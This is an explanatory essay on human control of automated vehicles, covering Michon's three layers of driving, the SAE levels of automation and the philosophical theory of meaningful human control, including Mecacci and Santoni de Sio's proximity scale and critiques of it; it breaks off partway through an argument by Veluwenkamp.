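# Human control of automated vehicles: driver and passenger intentions, levels of automation and the time scales of driving

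## Driving tasks, levels of automation and meaningful human control

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Some keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead while a person watches the road. Others, such as driverless taxis, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Traffic psychologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers who study human control of these vehicles ask which parts of driving a person should keep, and how far the vehicle's behaviour should depend on what that person wants. These questions are difficult partly because a vehicle brakes or changes lane within seconds, while the people inside it usually have aims that last for the whole journey, such as getting home safely.

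### One trip home in three layers

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driver's work into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Suppose a woman drives forty minutes home from her office. Before she sets off, she makes the strategic decisions to go straight home and to take the motorway rather than the slower road along the river. These decisions stand for the whole trip unless a closed road or a phone call changes her mind. On the motorway she comes up behind a lorry, waits for a gap in the next lane and overtakes, which is tactical work. Throughout the drive she also exercises operational control, making small steering corrections and braking when the car ahead slows down.

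Each layer has its own time scale. *Dynamic driving task (DDT) (updated)* (BSI, 2023) gives Michon's figures as milliseconds for operational functions, seconds for tactical functions and a longer, unspecified time for strategic ones. *Driver intervention performance assessment as a key aspect of L3–L4 automated vehicles* (Rodak, Budziszewski and colleagues, 2021) puts strategic control at intervals of minutes to hours. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since a driver who brakes for a hazard may well need a second or more. The time scales still differ widely. The woman's plan to get home lasts 2,400 seconds, so if overtaking the lorry takes her ten seconds, the manoeuvre takes up 1/240 of that time.

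*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) summarises the model as one in which higher layers coordinate and constrain the lower ones. The woman means to leave the motorway at the next exit, so she stays behind the last lorry before the exit, and to stay behind it she eases off the accelerator. Someone who watched only her foot could not tell whether she was slowing for the exit, for the lorry or because she felt tired.

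### The driving task, its limits and its fallback

Engineers divide Michon's scheme in two and call the lower part the dynamic driving task, which BSI defines as the real-time operational and tactical functions that a vehicle needs to travel safely in traffic. These include steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects and events, predicting what other road users will do, and manoeuvring. The definition excludes strategic functions, and an earlier version names trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints among the exclusions. Knowing that a system performs the entire dynamic driving task therefore does not tell us who chose the destination, or why.

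Most systems can perform the task only under the conditions their makers built them for, which are called their operational design domain. *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?* (Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen, 2025) includes environmental, geographical, infrastructural and time-of-day limits among these conditions. On the trip home, the domain might cover the motorway in dry weather and end at the exit, or earlier if heavy rain disables a sensor. A manufacturer can also extend the domain between trips by adding features in an overnight software update. Van Nes et al. regard this variation as confusing for drivers, who may find that the car can do less on the way home than it did that morning.

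BSI (2023) defines the fallback as the process that delivers the full driving task once the automation stops operating. Possible triggers include a mechanical breakdown, a fault in the automation, leaving the operational design domain and a driver who does not respond to a request to resume driving. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, also allows the user or the system to bring the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop, instead of continuing to drive. The manoeuvre used to reach that condition is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. FAME adds that the ability to drive does not imply the ability to perform the fallback. For example, a system may handle every ordinary situation on the motorway but still need a person when the motorway ends.

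### What a person must do at each level

The usual classification of driving automation is based on these concepts. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, publishes it in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

On behalf of six carmakers, Tellis presented a short series of questions for determining a feature's level of automation in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. A feature that controls neither steering nor speed on a sustained basis is at Level 0, and one that controls only one of them is at Level 1. A feature that controls both is at Level 2 if the driver has to supervise it in normal operation, and at Level 3 if the driver need not supervise it but must take over when it stops operating normally.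 A feature that needs neither supervision nor a driver to take over is at Level 4 if it works only under certain conditions and at Level 5 if it works under all conditions. Automatic emergency braking does not count towards any level, because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

The six levels of automation give the person one of four roles: driving, supervising, standing by or riding. Tellis illustrates the difference with a single hazard. A car is moving through a traffic jam on a straight road with its automation on when debris, which the automation cannot handle, falls from a truck into its path. At Level 2, the driver has to see the debris and act, because the system is not required to recognise the problem. Tellis therefore wants designers to avoid anything that encourages the driver to stop watching. At Level 3, the driver may have stopped watching, so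 the system has to detect that it is nearing its limits and alert her early enough for her to resume driving. It continues to drive for a limited time after the alert. At Level 4, the system must find a safe place and bring the car there itself.

The carmakers' principles also differ by level on what should happen when the person and the automation disagree. At Levels 2 and 3, the system must give priority to the driver's input at any time. At Level 4, it must refuse a request to switch it off if doing so would put the vehicle in a hazardous state. The carmakers thus rank general safety above what the person wants at that moment. That ranking may well be right, but it is a judgement about whose reasons should prevail, and the definition of Level 4 does not require it. *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide, describes the user's position at the highest levels mostly in terms of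 permissions. Users need not drive, perform the fallback or decide how to reach a minimal risk condition, but they may ask the system to disengage and may then become the driver.

The following table shows Michon's layers alongside the SAE levels. SAE International assigns the tasks and roles. The entries on control are an interpretation of those assignments and apply while the feature is on.

| SAE level | The person's role | Operational control | Tactical control | Strategic control |
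|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drives | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Drives, with sustained help in steering or speed | Person and system | Person | Person |
| 2 | Supervises and corrects | System, under supervision | Person, even where the system carries out a manoeuvre | Person |
| 3 | Stands by to take over | System, until the person takes over | System, until the person takes over | Person |
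| 4 | Rides, within the operational design domain | System | System | Person, or whoever dispatches the vehicle |
| 5 | Rides, under all conditions | System | System | Person, or whoever dispatches the vehicle |

The entry for tactical control at Level 2 is the most debatable. Some cars at this level change lanes by themselves, and one could say that the system then holds tactical control. But the driver remains responsible for noticing and responding to objects and events, and she must be ready to cancel the manoeuvre at any moment, so in an important sense it is still hers.

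By early 2026, there were systems at every level except Level 5. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* lists systems from BMW, Ford and Tesla at Level 2, cars from Honda (2021) and Mercedes-Benz (2023) at Level 3, and the driverless taxis that Waymo introduced in 2020 at Level 4. Level 2 systems, which the driver must supervise, are already common. According to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, the Chinese industry ministry put their penetration rate in passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent in July 2026.

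SAE International first issued the taxonomy in January 2014. The current edition dates from April 2021 and replaced one from June 2018. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. A standards retailer lists the 2021 SAE edition as current, and there is no sign of a revision in 2025 or 2026. Older paraphrases still circulate and can mislead. Rodak and colleagues, who worked from the 2018 edition, write in their abstract that automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 demands continuous vigilance, but then explain that a Level 3 driver need not constantly monitor the road or the system. The second description is correct, because a Level 3 driver has to be receptive to an alert, which is a much weaker duty than vigilance.

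### What the levels leave open

A level of automation describes a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can operate at several levels in one trip. The woman on her way home might change roles twice without changing her plan: she supervises a Level 2 system on the open motorway, stands by while a Level 3 system handles a traffic jam, and drives the last streets herself.

SAE International's levels define roles by what the design expects of people, not by what people actually do. In SAE's own example, a driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that regulates speed and distance, and then neglects the road still has the role of driver. This rule is sensible for a classification, since a car's level should not change whenever its driver stops paying attention. But it also means that the levels are not evidence that people can perform the roles they define. Van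 Nes and colleagues doubt that people can. They describe mode confusion, in which drivers do not know which tasks the system has taken on, and over-reliance, which they consider a logical consequence of systems that work well most of the time. People perform worst when they have far too much or far too little to do, and the intermediate levels expose them to both, with long stretches of monitoring followed by a sudden takeover.

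Van Nes and her co-authors propose assigning control according to fitness, with the driver's fitness (alertness, attention, physical and emotional state) on one axis and the automation's fitness (sensors, data processing, road and weather) on the other. If rain disables a sensor, the driver should have control. If a phone message distracts the driver, the automation should take over or offer to do so. When neither is fit, the vehicle should come to a safe stop, although they consider a standstill unsatisfactory and would prefer a design that prevents this situation. Their objection is reasonable, since stopping on the hard shoulder doesn't get the driver home. However, both axes measure the capacity to drive, so they help decide who should be driving at a given moment but don't address the purpose of the drive.

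The same is true of the SAE levels. SAE International meant its taxonomy to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", and put "control" on its list of deprecated terms. As the last column of the table shows, strategic control barely changes between Level 0 and Level 5, because the dynamic driving task never included it. Two Level 4 taxis with identical equipment and the same division of tasks can therefore serve different people's aims, if one takes the route its passenger prefers and the other takes the route that suits the company's next booking.

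### Meaningful human control

The concept of meaningful human control, which addresses this gap, came from a debate about autonomous weapon systems, robots that select and engage targets without further human intervention once launched. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report three objections to these weapons. Robots of the near future may be unable to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as between combatants and civilians. Some critics, including the Holy See, hold that no machine should have power over a human life, however good it is. Finally, when such a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold any soldier or commander responsible, a problem that philosophers call the responsibility gap.

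Campaigners and diplomats summed up these worries in the principle that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of lethal force and so remain morally responsible for it. The principle won wide agreement, even among people who disagreed about what it required. But policy-makers and engineers had no theory from which to derive a law or a design, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one.

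They first argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. Someone whose job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on has a causal influence, but lacks the information and options to decide anything. Even a substantial causal contribution may not be enough if the person lacks the psychological capacity to respond well in the circumstances or does not know what the system can do. They note that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity before it assigns responsibility. Holding someone responsible without these would be unfair and difficult for courts to enforce.

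A supervising driver fits this description well. She is in the loop with her hands near the wheel, but after watching an uneventful road for half an hour, she may be unable to respond to an event that requires her to act.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on the notion of guidance control, which they adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causal, perhaps deterministic, explanations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions from this notion, both necessary for a system to be under meaningful human control.

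Under the **tracking** condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.

**Tracing** requires that the outcome of the system's operation can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concentrated on tracking because earlier work had already examined tracing in dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or the automation can drive. They describe tracking as covariation, meaning that the system's behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons change. Suppose it starts to rain on the way home and the woman now has reason to want a lower speed and a longer gap. A car that slows down tracks that reason, but one that continues as before because the rain is still within its technical limits does not. The test is partly hypothetical, since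 it concerns what the car would have done if her reasons had been different. One uneventful trip therefore cannot settle it, because the car may have done what she wanted by coincidence.

Tracing, in their version, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to appreciate their own moral responsibility for what it does. These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. A manufacturer may know the limits of its automation and of human attention, but shift the responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car or her own ability to retake control. The tracing condition then fails because neither of them has both kinds of understanding.

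The theory also became more practical between 2018 and 2019. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had stated necessary conditions, which a system either meets or does not. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can satisfy to different degrees. This is more useful to engineers choosing between two imperfect designs, but it removes the clear threshold, so a regulator would have to decide how much tracking is enough.

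### A car that responds only to a destination

We can see how much the two conditions add by taking Michon's layers as a definition of control. On that definition, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio paraphrase it, a system is under an agent's control to the extent that its behaviour responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Since a response to any one of these counts as control, an agent loses control only when the vehicle no longer responds at any of the three layers.

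Suppose the woman gets into a car that accepts only a destination, and she enters her home address. The car joins the motorway, closes up behind a lorry and pulls out to overtake in heavy spray. She would have preferred to stay behind the lorry and arrive ten minutes later after a calmer drive, but she has no way to tell the car this. By the paraphrased definition, she was in control because the car followed her strategic plan and took her home, even though its manoeuvres went against what she wanted from the trip.

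Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this notion of control "lowly demanding" and see two dangers in it. The first is to safety, because people may seem to be in control when their control is very loose and their general plans are carried out through processes that they neither understand nor influence. The second is to responsibility, because the definition applies to software as well as to people. The automation therefore counts as the operational controller of the car, although only a human being can be held responsible for a crash.

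In fairness to Michon, he was describing a driver's tasks, and in 1985 the driver performed all of them. The definition is Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's own reconstruction, and they concede that it is unclear how far the three layers correspond to control in general. The definition also allows for degrees of control, so a defender could reply that the woman has some control but very little. The objection is therefore strongest against using the layers today to show that the occupant of an automated car is in charge of it. That argument will become more tempting as more of the route can be automated. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is bringing a "point-to-point" driver-assistance system to the United States, with early access in selected Californian cities from December 2026.

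Meaningful human control requires a vehicle to respond to more than the choice of destination, but it does not require the occupant to do more of the driving. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio include the road, its signs and the surrounding institutions in the driving system, and designers, policy-makers and society at large among its possible controllers. A traffic light reflects somebody's intention, so a car that stops at it responds to a human reason even if everyone on board is asleep. On this view, a vehicle can become more autonomous and come under more human control at the same time.

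A vehicle therefore has many reasons to respond to, and they conflict. The woman wants to be home before dinner, to arrive unharmed and, at this moment, to stay behind the lorry. The legislator wants her below the speed limit, and the driver in the next lane wants some room. Tracking requires the vehicle to respond to the *relevant* reasons of the relevant people, but it does not specify which reasons or people those are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio recognise that a vague idea of relevance invites arbitrary design choices, so they propose ordering reasons by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. That order does not settle which reasons should take priority, and the right priority may depend on whether the woman is supervising the car, standing by or only riding in it. Which of a person's aims should the vehicle follow when it acts in seconds and those aims span minutes?

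## The philosophical argument: ordering reasons by their closeness to what the vehicle does

In a paper published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio answer this question by first setting out the order of reasons, which they call the proximity scale, and then suggesting a procedure for choosing among them. The scale draws on sixty years of work in the philosophy of action, but the procedure is their own and is much easier to dispute.

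### From intentions to a scale

Their oldest source is Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957), which distinguishes three kinds of intention. The intention may coincide with the action, as when a person opens a door intentionally. It may accompany the action, as when a person enters a flat with the intention of stealing something. Or it may come before the action, as when a person intends to go to the cinema tonight. Intentions can therefore be closer to or further from what a person does. Anscombe also held that an intention matters because it makes sense of behaviour, not because of its causal role. Physiology may well explain better why the thief's hand moved, but it leaves out what he was trying to do.

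Michael Bratman extended this work to plans in the 1980s. Alfred Mele, summarising him later, called an intention for the present moment proximal and an intention for a later time distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with those of others. According to Bratman, these intentions make coordination possible because they control behaviour, resist reconsideration to some extent, and dispose a person to look for ways to carry them out and to avoid intentions inconsistent with them. The woman who has decided to drive straight home from her office does not reconsider at every exit, and she also rules out dinner in town.

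Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, since they coordinate and structure more immediate intentions much as plans do. A speed limit, for example, settles in advance what a driver would otherwise have to decide on every stretch of road. On this view, some of the reasons that explain a person's behaviour are shared with everyone else on the road.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take the phrase "accordion effect" from Donald Davidson. One can explain the same action by a narrow or a wide set of reasons, just as one can squeeze or stretch an accordion. In their example, a vehicle steers right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, but she also wants to get home, to go to bed early so that she is rested tomorrow, and to do well in her profession. These reasons are compatible, and each explains the turn.

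Philosophers developed these ideas to make sense of what people do, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply them to what a vehicle does. When the woman steers, the intention and the movement are both hers, but when an automated car steers, somebody has to build the connection between its movement and her intention, or a legislator's. It is then no longer enough that the intention makes sense of the movement. If a mapping error made the car turn off at her exit, her wish to go home would make sense of the turn, but the car would have turned off whatever she wanted.

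### What makes a reason distant

A reason's distance from what the vehicle does depends on both time and complexity. The intention to brake, accelerate or steer left is close in time to what the car does, explains it in detail and usually does not break down into anything simpler. The plan to drive home is further away and includes taking a certain road, which includes braking before the junction, steering right and accelerating out of the bend. The plan affects the car only through these simpler reasons.

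The person who has the plan does not also need to have the simpler reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that people who take a train, a bus or a taxi intend to be in a certain place at a certain time, but form no intention about speed or route. Passengers have always left the proximal reasons to a driver, and in a driverless taxi they leave them to the machine and its designers.

The scale measures only how close reasons are to the vehicle's behaviour relative to one another, so a delay that affects them all equally does not change their order. When an operator on Earth steers a Mars rover away from a crater, the rover turns about 14 minutes later. Her intention to steer is then very far from the behaviour in clock time, but it is still the most proximal reason, because the same delay applies to her other reasons, such as her plan to reach a certain rock by evening.

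This is correct about the order, but the delay still matters to control. If the woman's car took 14 minutes to respond to her foot, she would cover more than a third of her forty-minute journey before it braked. Her intention would have the same place on the scale, although no one would say that she could control the car. The proximity scale gives only the order of reasons, so we also need to know whether the vehicle can respond to a given reason before it is too late.

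Ordering reasons by time can also give a different result from ordering them by complexity. A plan to stop at the second lay-by ahead is simple but ten minutes away, while swerving to spare a dog takes a second but may express a general attitude to animals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not explain how to combine time and complexity when they conflict. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) notes that they never define the scale exactly, though he still finds it useful.

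Mecacci and Santoni de Sio intend the scale to be continuous, and they regard Bratman's two classes of intention and Michon's three layers of driving as ways of dividing it. Classes help to match reasons with the people who typically have them, and their number can vary with the context. Later work often presents the scale as four fixed levels, with norms and values above Michon's three. This simplifies the original scale and may describe driving too neatly. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), whose categories came from its own data, reports that several overlapping reasons from different layers often apply to a single manoeuvre.

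Another simplification is to put people on the scale instead of their reasons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, restates the distinction as one between distal reasons, which describe why a system adopts a strategy, and proximal reasons, which describe how it applies one. He then assigns distal values and norms to society and proximal reasons to the driver, and reports an extension of the scale that includes the vehicle's control system and its surroundings. This works as a rule of thumb, but knowing who has a reason does not tell us how distal it is. The woman's ambition to do well in her profession is about as distal as a reason can be, yet it is hers alone, while the council that paints a stop line across a junction has a proximal reason, since it wants cars to stop at precisely that spot.

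### Two rules and two drives home

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio next ask how an engineer with "imaginary—yet quite imaginable" technology might use the scale. They offer a procedure with two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Respond to the most proximal of the reasons that rule 1 allows.

Suppose the reasons in a situation are r₁, r₂, …, rₙ, ordered from most proximal to most distal. Rule 1 keeps a reason only if it conflicts with none of the reasons after it. Rule 2 then selects the lowest-numbered reason that remains. Since no reason comes after rₙ, Rule 1 always keeps it, so the procedure always selects a reason.

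They illustrate the procedure with two stories. In the first, Lucy is driving home on a winter night in dense fog. Her expensive car has an autopilot, but she is a little technophobic and drives herself. Near a dark alley the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wrecked car still smoking on the road. Lucy then pulls over in a safe spot to check the situation.

Lucy's most proximal reason is to keep driving straight on, and a more distal one is to get home safely. For most of the trip they do not conflict, so the car lets her drive. When the wreck brings them into conflict, rule 1 excludes the intention to keep straight on, and the car acts on her plan to get home safely. Lucy cannot see the conflict because she does not know about the wreck, so the car needs information about the road that she lacks, as well as information about what she wants.

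John, who lives near Lucy, comes to the same place at about the same time. He has had a long day at work and has the autopilot on. His car steers slowly around the site and begins to pull over. John knows that he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The dashboard announces an emergency procedure, the steering wheel spins loosely and the pedals stop working. The car parks with its hazard lights on and makes an emergency call. A voice tells John to put on his safety vest and offer his help, and he gets out.

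John's wish to accelerate and his plan to go home both conflict with the legal duty to rescue, which is further from what the vehicle does. Rule 1 excludes both, leaving only the duty. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio justify the duty's position by saying that it is more general than John's plan and further away in time. The claim about time is odd, because John acquired the duty a minute ago, when he came upon the crash, but has been looking forward to going home all evening. The duty's position must therefore depend mainly on its generality.

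The stories also show how much depends on what counts as a "conflict". Driving by hand in dense fog is riskier from the start, so one could say that even before Lucy leaves her parking space, her wish to drive conflicts with her plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that this would matter only if the system contained a more distal reason to that effect, such as a regulation that bans manual driving as unsafe. But by their own account, her plan to get home safely is already such a reason. Risk comes in degrees, while rule 1 requires a yes-or-no answer, so somebody has to decide how much risk amounts to a conflict.

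Rule 1 as it stands has a further difficulty. Suppose the woman from the office would like to stop for coffee, but she also plans to be home by seven, and the coffee would make her late. However, she set off so late that she could be home by seven only by breaking the speed limit. The speed limit rules out the deadline, and the deadline rules out the coffee. Read literally, the procedure excludes the coffee because of a deadline that is itself excluded. An engineer could repair this by starting at the distal end and letting only the surviving reasons exclude others. The speed limit would then eliminate the deadline before it could rule out the coffee.

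Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the procedure as one example, which seems to favour safety over individual freedom and gives priority to the rules of society. They say that other procedures could favour some proximal reasons and leave more control to users. Their general claim is only that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people. They do not advocate cars that track the interests of crash victims. Reasonable people may disagree about which distal reasons a vehicle should respond to.

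### How more automation can mean more control

An ordinary car responds almost perfectly to its driver's proximal reasons. It slows when she brakes and turns when she turns the wheel. A dual-mode vehicle does this too, since it changes mode when its driver tells it to and returns control when she touches the pedals. Even the Tesla in the fatal crash of 2016 would have slowed if its driver had braked.

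Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this is too little. A driver who takes his hands off the wheel gives up operating the car, but he still intends to arrive alive. If the car can detect neither the obstacle ahead nor his inattention, neither he nor the car is acting on that intention. They call this a control gap. A car that detected his inattention could slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane. It would be more automated, and it would also respond to more of what its driver wants. They conclude that more automation can increase meaningful human control, provided designers use it to make the system more responsive to the relevant reasons.

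The argument is convincing for a supervising driver, who has handed the steering to the system but still has an aim that the system may defeat. However, it concerns only tracking, not tracing. The more situations a system handles by itself, the harder it may be to find a person who understands what it can do. A software update could therefore improve tracking while weakening tracing, and the theory includes no way to weigh the gain against the loss.

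Philosophers who write about weapons also dispute whether a human has to take part at the moment of action. Wood argues that it can be permissible to deploy weapons that select and engage targets without human input or oversight at the time. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need only a weaker claim, since their examples have a person in the car. They ask which of that person's reasons the car should serve.

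### Whether the car has to understand reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that applying these rules does not require a car that understands reasons. They consider it a common misunderstanding to object, as an engineer may, that no car can apply the rules because machines lack the grasp of meaning needed to recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. The driving system includes people as well as the car, so a human will sometimes respond to the reasons. In other cases designers can build the response into the technology, so that the car never has to work out what anyone means.

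Engineers have since done something like this. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) models the driver's reason for not lingering behind a cyclist as a score that starts to fall once the car has followed closely for longer than the driver would accept. The software can calculate this score from measurements of time and distance, without a model of impatience.

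The reply works for conflicts that a designer has foreseen. The designer of Lucy's car has already worked out that hitting things is incompatible with a safe arrival, so the car only has to detect an obstacle and follow a standing instruction. The reply works less well for John's car, which has to recognise that there may be injured people in the wreck and perhaps that nobody else is already helping them. It also works less well for a passenger in labour, because a clock or distance sensor can't detect her reason to hurry.

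Since 2019, machines have become able to respond to reasons that people put to them in words. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, change their driving decisions when the prompt contains human reasons. In a scene with a cyclist ahead and an oncoming vehicle, the model was more likely to choose to overtake when another vehicle was waiting behind. The difficulty has now shifted from recognising reasons to ranking them. The model's response may not have been a good one, since the impatience of a following driver seems a poor reason to pull out in front of oncoming traffic.

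### Whether a distant reason carries more weight

Rule 1 always gives priority to the more distal reason, but nothing in the definition of the scale supports this. A reason is distal because it is remote and complex, and neither property makes it important. In the accordion example's list of reasons for steering right, doing well in one's profession is more distal than getting home. If a slightly reckless drive would give the woman another hour's sleep before an important meeting, the procedure would put her career before her safety. Traffic law would usually prevent this because it is more distal still, but her protection would then come from the law rather than from the order of her own reasons.

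A defender of this ordering can appeal to Bratman. Plans constrain the intentions that come under them, and someone who let every passing impulse defeat her plans would hardly have plans at all. This gives the distal reason a real claim to priority when both reasons belong to one person and one is part of her plan for carrying out the other, but not when the reasons belong to different people. John never adopted the duty to rescue as part of his plan for the evening. The duty binds him because the law has authority over him, and explaining why requires a theory of that authority, which distance on a scale cannot replace.

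Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a more general difficulty. Following Raz, he argues that often neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good either. The usual view of rational choice, on which one should choose the better option and pick at random between equally good ones, does not cover such cases. Raz's example is a choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, yet it would be strange to call them exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the matter, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski says that in such cases the reasons underdetermine the choice.

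He then argues that if a "proximity value" on the scale is a score for the weight of a reason, it presupposes a common unit for measuring reasons, which may not exist. He compares scoring reasons this way to calculating the perfect response to a mutiny among unpaid soldiers, where an officer has to balance deterrence against reconciliation and no amount of computing power would reveal a single best answer.

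This is a slightly unfair reading of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who write that only the relative position of reasons matters. Reasons can be put in order without a unit of measurement. We can say that Lucy's intention to steer is closer to the car's behaviour than her plan to go home without saying how many times closer. But if proximity is only an order of closeness, it does not measure weight, and rule 1 lacks the support that a measure of weight would have given it.

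The reply does not refute Kozlovski's main point either. Suppose the woman can take the motorway, which is faster, or the road along the river, which is prettier. Both routes are safe and legal, and both lead home. No distal reason excludes either, and if she has expressed no preference, there is no proximal reason for the car to follow. Kozlovski mentions two ways of deciding such cases. One is to choose a more precise standard, more or less arbitrarily, and apply it. The other comes from Ruth Chang, who holds that a person can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason for it.

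He leaves it to others to apply these ideas to meaningful human control, but for vehicles the time scales suggest how decisions might be divided between passenger and designer. Choosing a route can take minutes, so the car can ask its passenger and let her commit herself. If the car has two seconds to decide whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, she has no time to commit herself, and a designer must have set the standard beforehand. If Chang is right, a car that chooses the route without asking takes away a small decision that was properly the passenger's, even when it chooses well.

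### Changing one's mind and being overridden

Now suppose the woman is a passenger in a driverless taxi. Halfway home, she tells it to take the next exit because she has decided to visit her sister. This looks like a proximal reason, because she has only just formed it and it concerns a turn the taxi must make within the next minute. It conflicts with her more distal plan to go home, which the taxi has followed for the last twenty minutes. Under rule 1, the taxi would drive past the exit.

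Bratman's qualification that plans resist reconsideration only to some extent answers this. The woman has reconsidered and dropped her plan to go home, so it no longer conflicts with her new intention. Her plan to visit her sister is just as distal as the one it replaces. On this account, a vehicle should keep to a person's plan when she slips from it, as Lucy did, but drop the plan when she revises it.

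The vehicle then has to tell a slip from a change of plan, and the same hand movement may be either. A change of destination usually leaves a few seconds to ask "Do you want to go there instead?", and a wrong answer leads to a detour. Lucy's car had no time to ask, but it could assume that she had not decided to hit the wreck. The person's role also matters. A passenger who speaks to a taxi almost certainly means what she says, but a drowsy driver on standby who pulls at the wheel may be half asleep.

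The procedure also lets the car override people for reasons they are not acting on. This seems paternalistic, but philosophers usually define paternalism as interference with a person for her own good, and John's car stops for the sake of the people in the wreck. He might, with some justification, call it coercive instead, because the car makes him stop for a duty that only he can perform. The procedure breaks the carmakers' principles that Tellis presented, which let the automation prevail only to prevent a hazard. Driving past an accident need not endanger the vehicle, even if it is shabby.

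*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) gives a milder version of the story, with no mention of unresponsive pedals. The car recognises an accident, slows down, pulls off the road and then reminds the driver of the duty to assist possible victims. Most people would probably find this version easier to accept, and it leaves the moral decision to the driver, who is the only one in the car able to make it.

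Lucy's case is the truly paternalistic one, though it is mild. The car interferes for about a second to serve an aim that is plainly hers, and she would surely be grateful. But suppose she dislikes the autopilot because she believes that not entrusting herself to machines is part of a good life. Her wish to hold the wheel then expresses a lasting value, which is more distal than tonight's plan to get home. Whether the procedure respects her wish therefore depends on how broadly we describe the wish, and the accordion effect implies that the broad and narrow descriptions are both legitimate.

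In a harder case from Kozlovski, a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he means to gamble away his child's college fund. He also has a more distal reason, which is to provide for his child. A car that had this information and followed the two rules would not take him. Kozlovski doubts that this is right, as would most people who imagine owning such a car. He suggests that designers could exclude the choice of destination from what the car assesses. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could accept this, since they allow for procedures that put some of the user's reasons first. But it would change the two rules considerably, because passengers would then decide where to go, however foolish the choice, though not how fast to drive there.

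### Whose reasons they are

Veluwenkamp objects that the intentions, plans, values and norms called "reasons" so far are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which a person acts. On Davidson's account, a motivating reason is a belief paired with a desire. People can have one kind without the other. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

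The distinction between motivating and normative reasons applies to both proximal and distal reasons. In the fog, Lucy's belief that the road is clear gives her a proximal motivating reason to keep straight on, while the wreck is a proximal normative reason to swerve. At the more distal end, a driver may want to get home early for the sake of her career and be wrong that this will help it.

Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. The theory of meaningful human control owes much of its appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, who tie responsibility to the ability to respond to reasons. They consider a drug addict with irresistible desires less than responsible for taking the drug. She acts on her motivating reasons but cannot respond to the normative reasons for stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would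 be fully in control.

Reason internalists reply that a person's normative reasons always depend on her motivations. Veluwenkamp answers that many internalists mean the motivations she would have under ideal conditions, so a car that tracked her actual intentions would still track the wrong thing. Those who mean her actual motivations must accept that a thoroughly bad person has no reason to behave well. Veluwenkamp allows them that option, and says that he has then at least exposed an assumption about reasons that the theory depends on.

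Normative reasons bring a problem of their own. A reason is agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it, as when I have a reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. It is agent-neutral if it does not, as when the reason for the visit is that it would produce a certain amount of happiness. Anyone who could produce as much happiness by visiting someone else would have an equally strong reason to do that. Classical utilitarians, who hold that we should do whatever maximises happiness, believe that all moral reasons are of this neutral kind. Veluwenkamp's argument then runs as follows:

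1. An account of meaningful human control should identify who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in identifying that person.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play this part.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with theories on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

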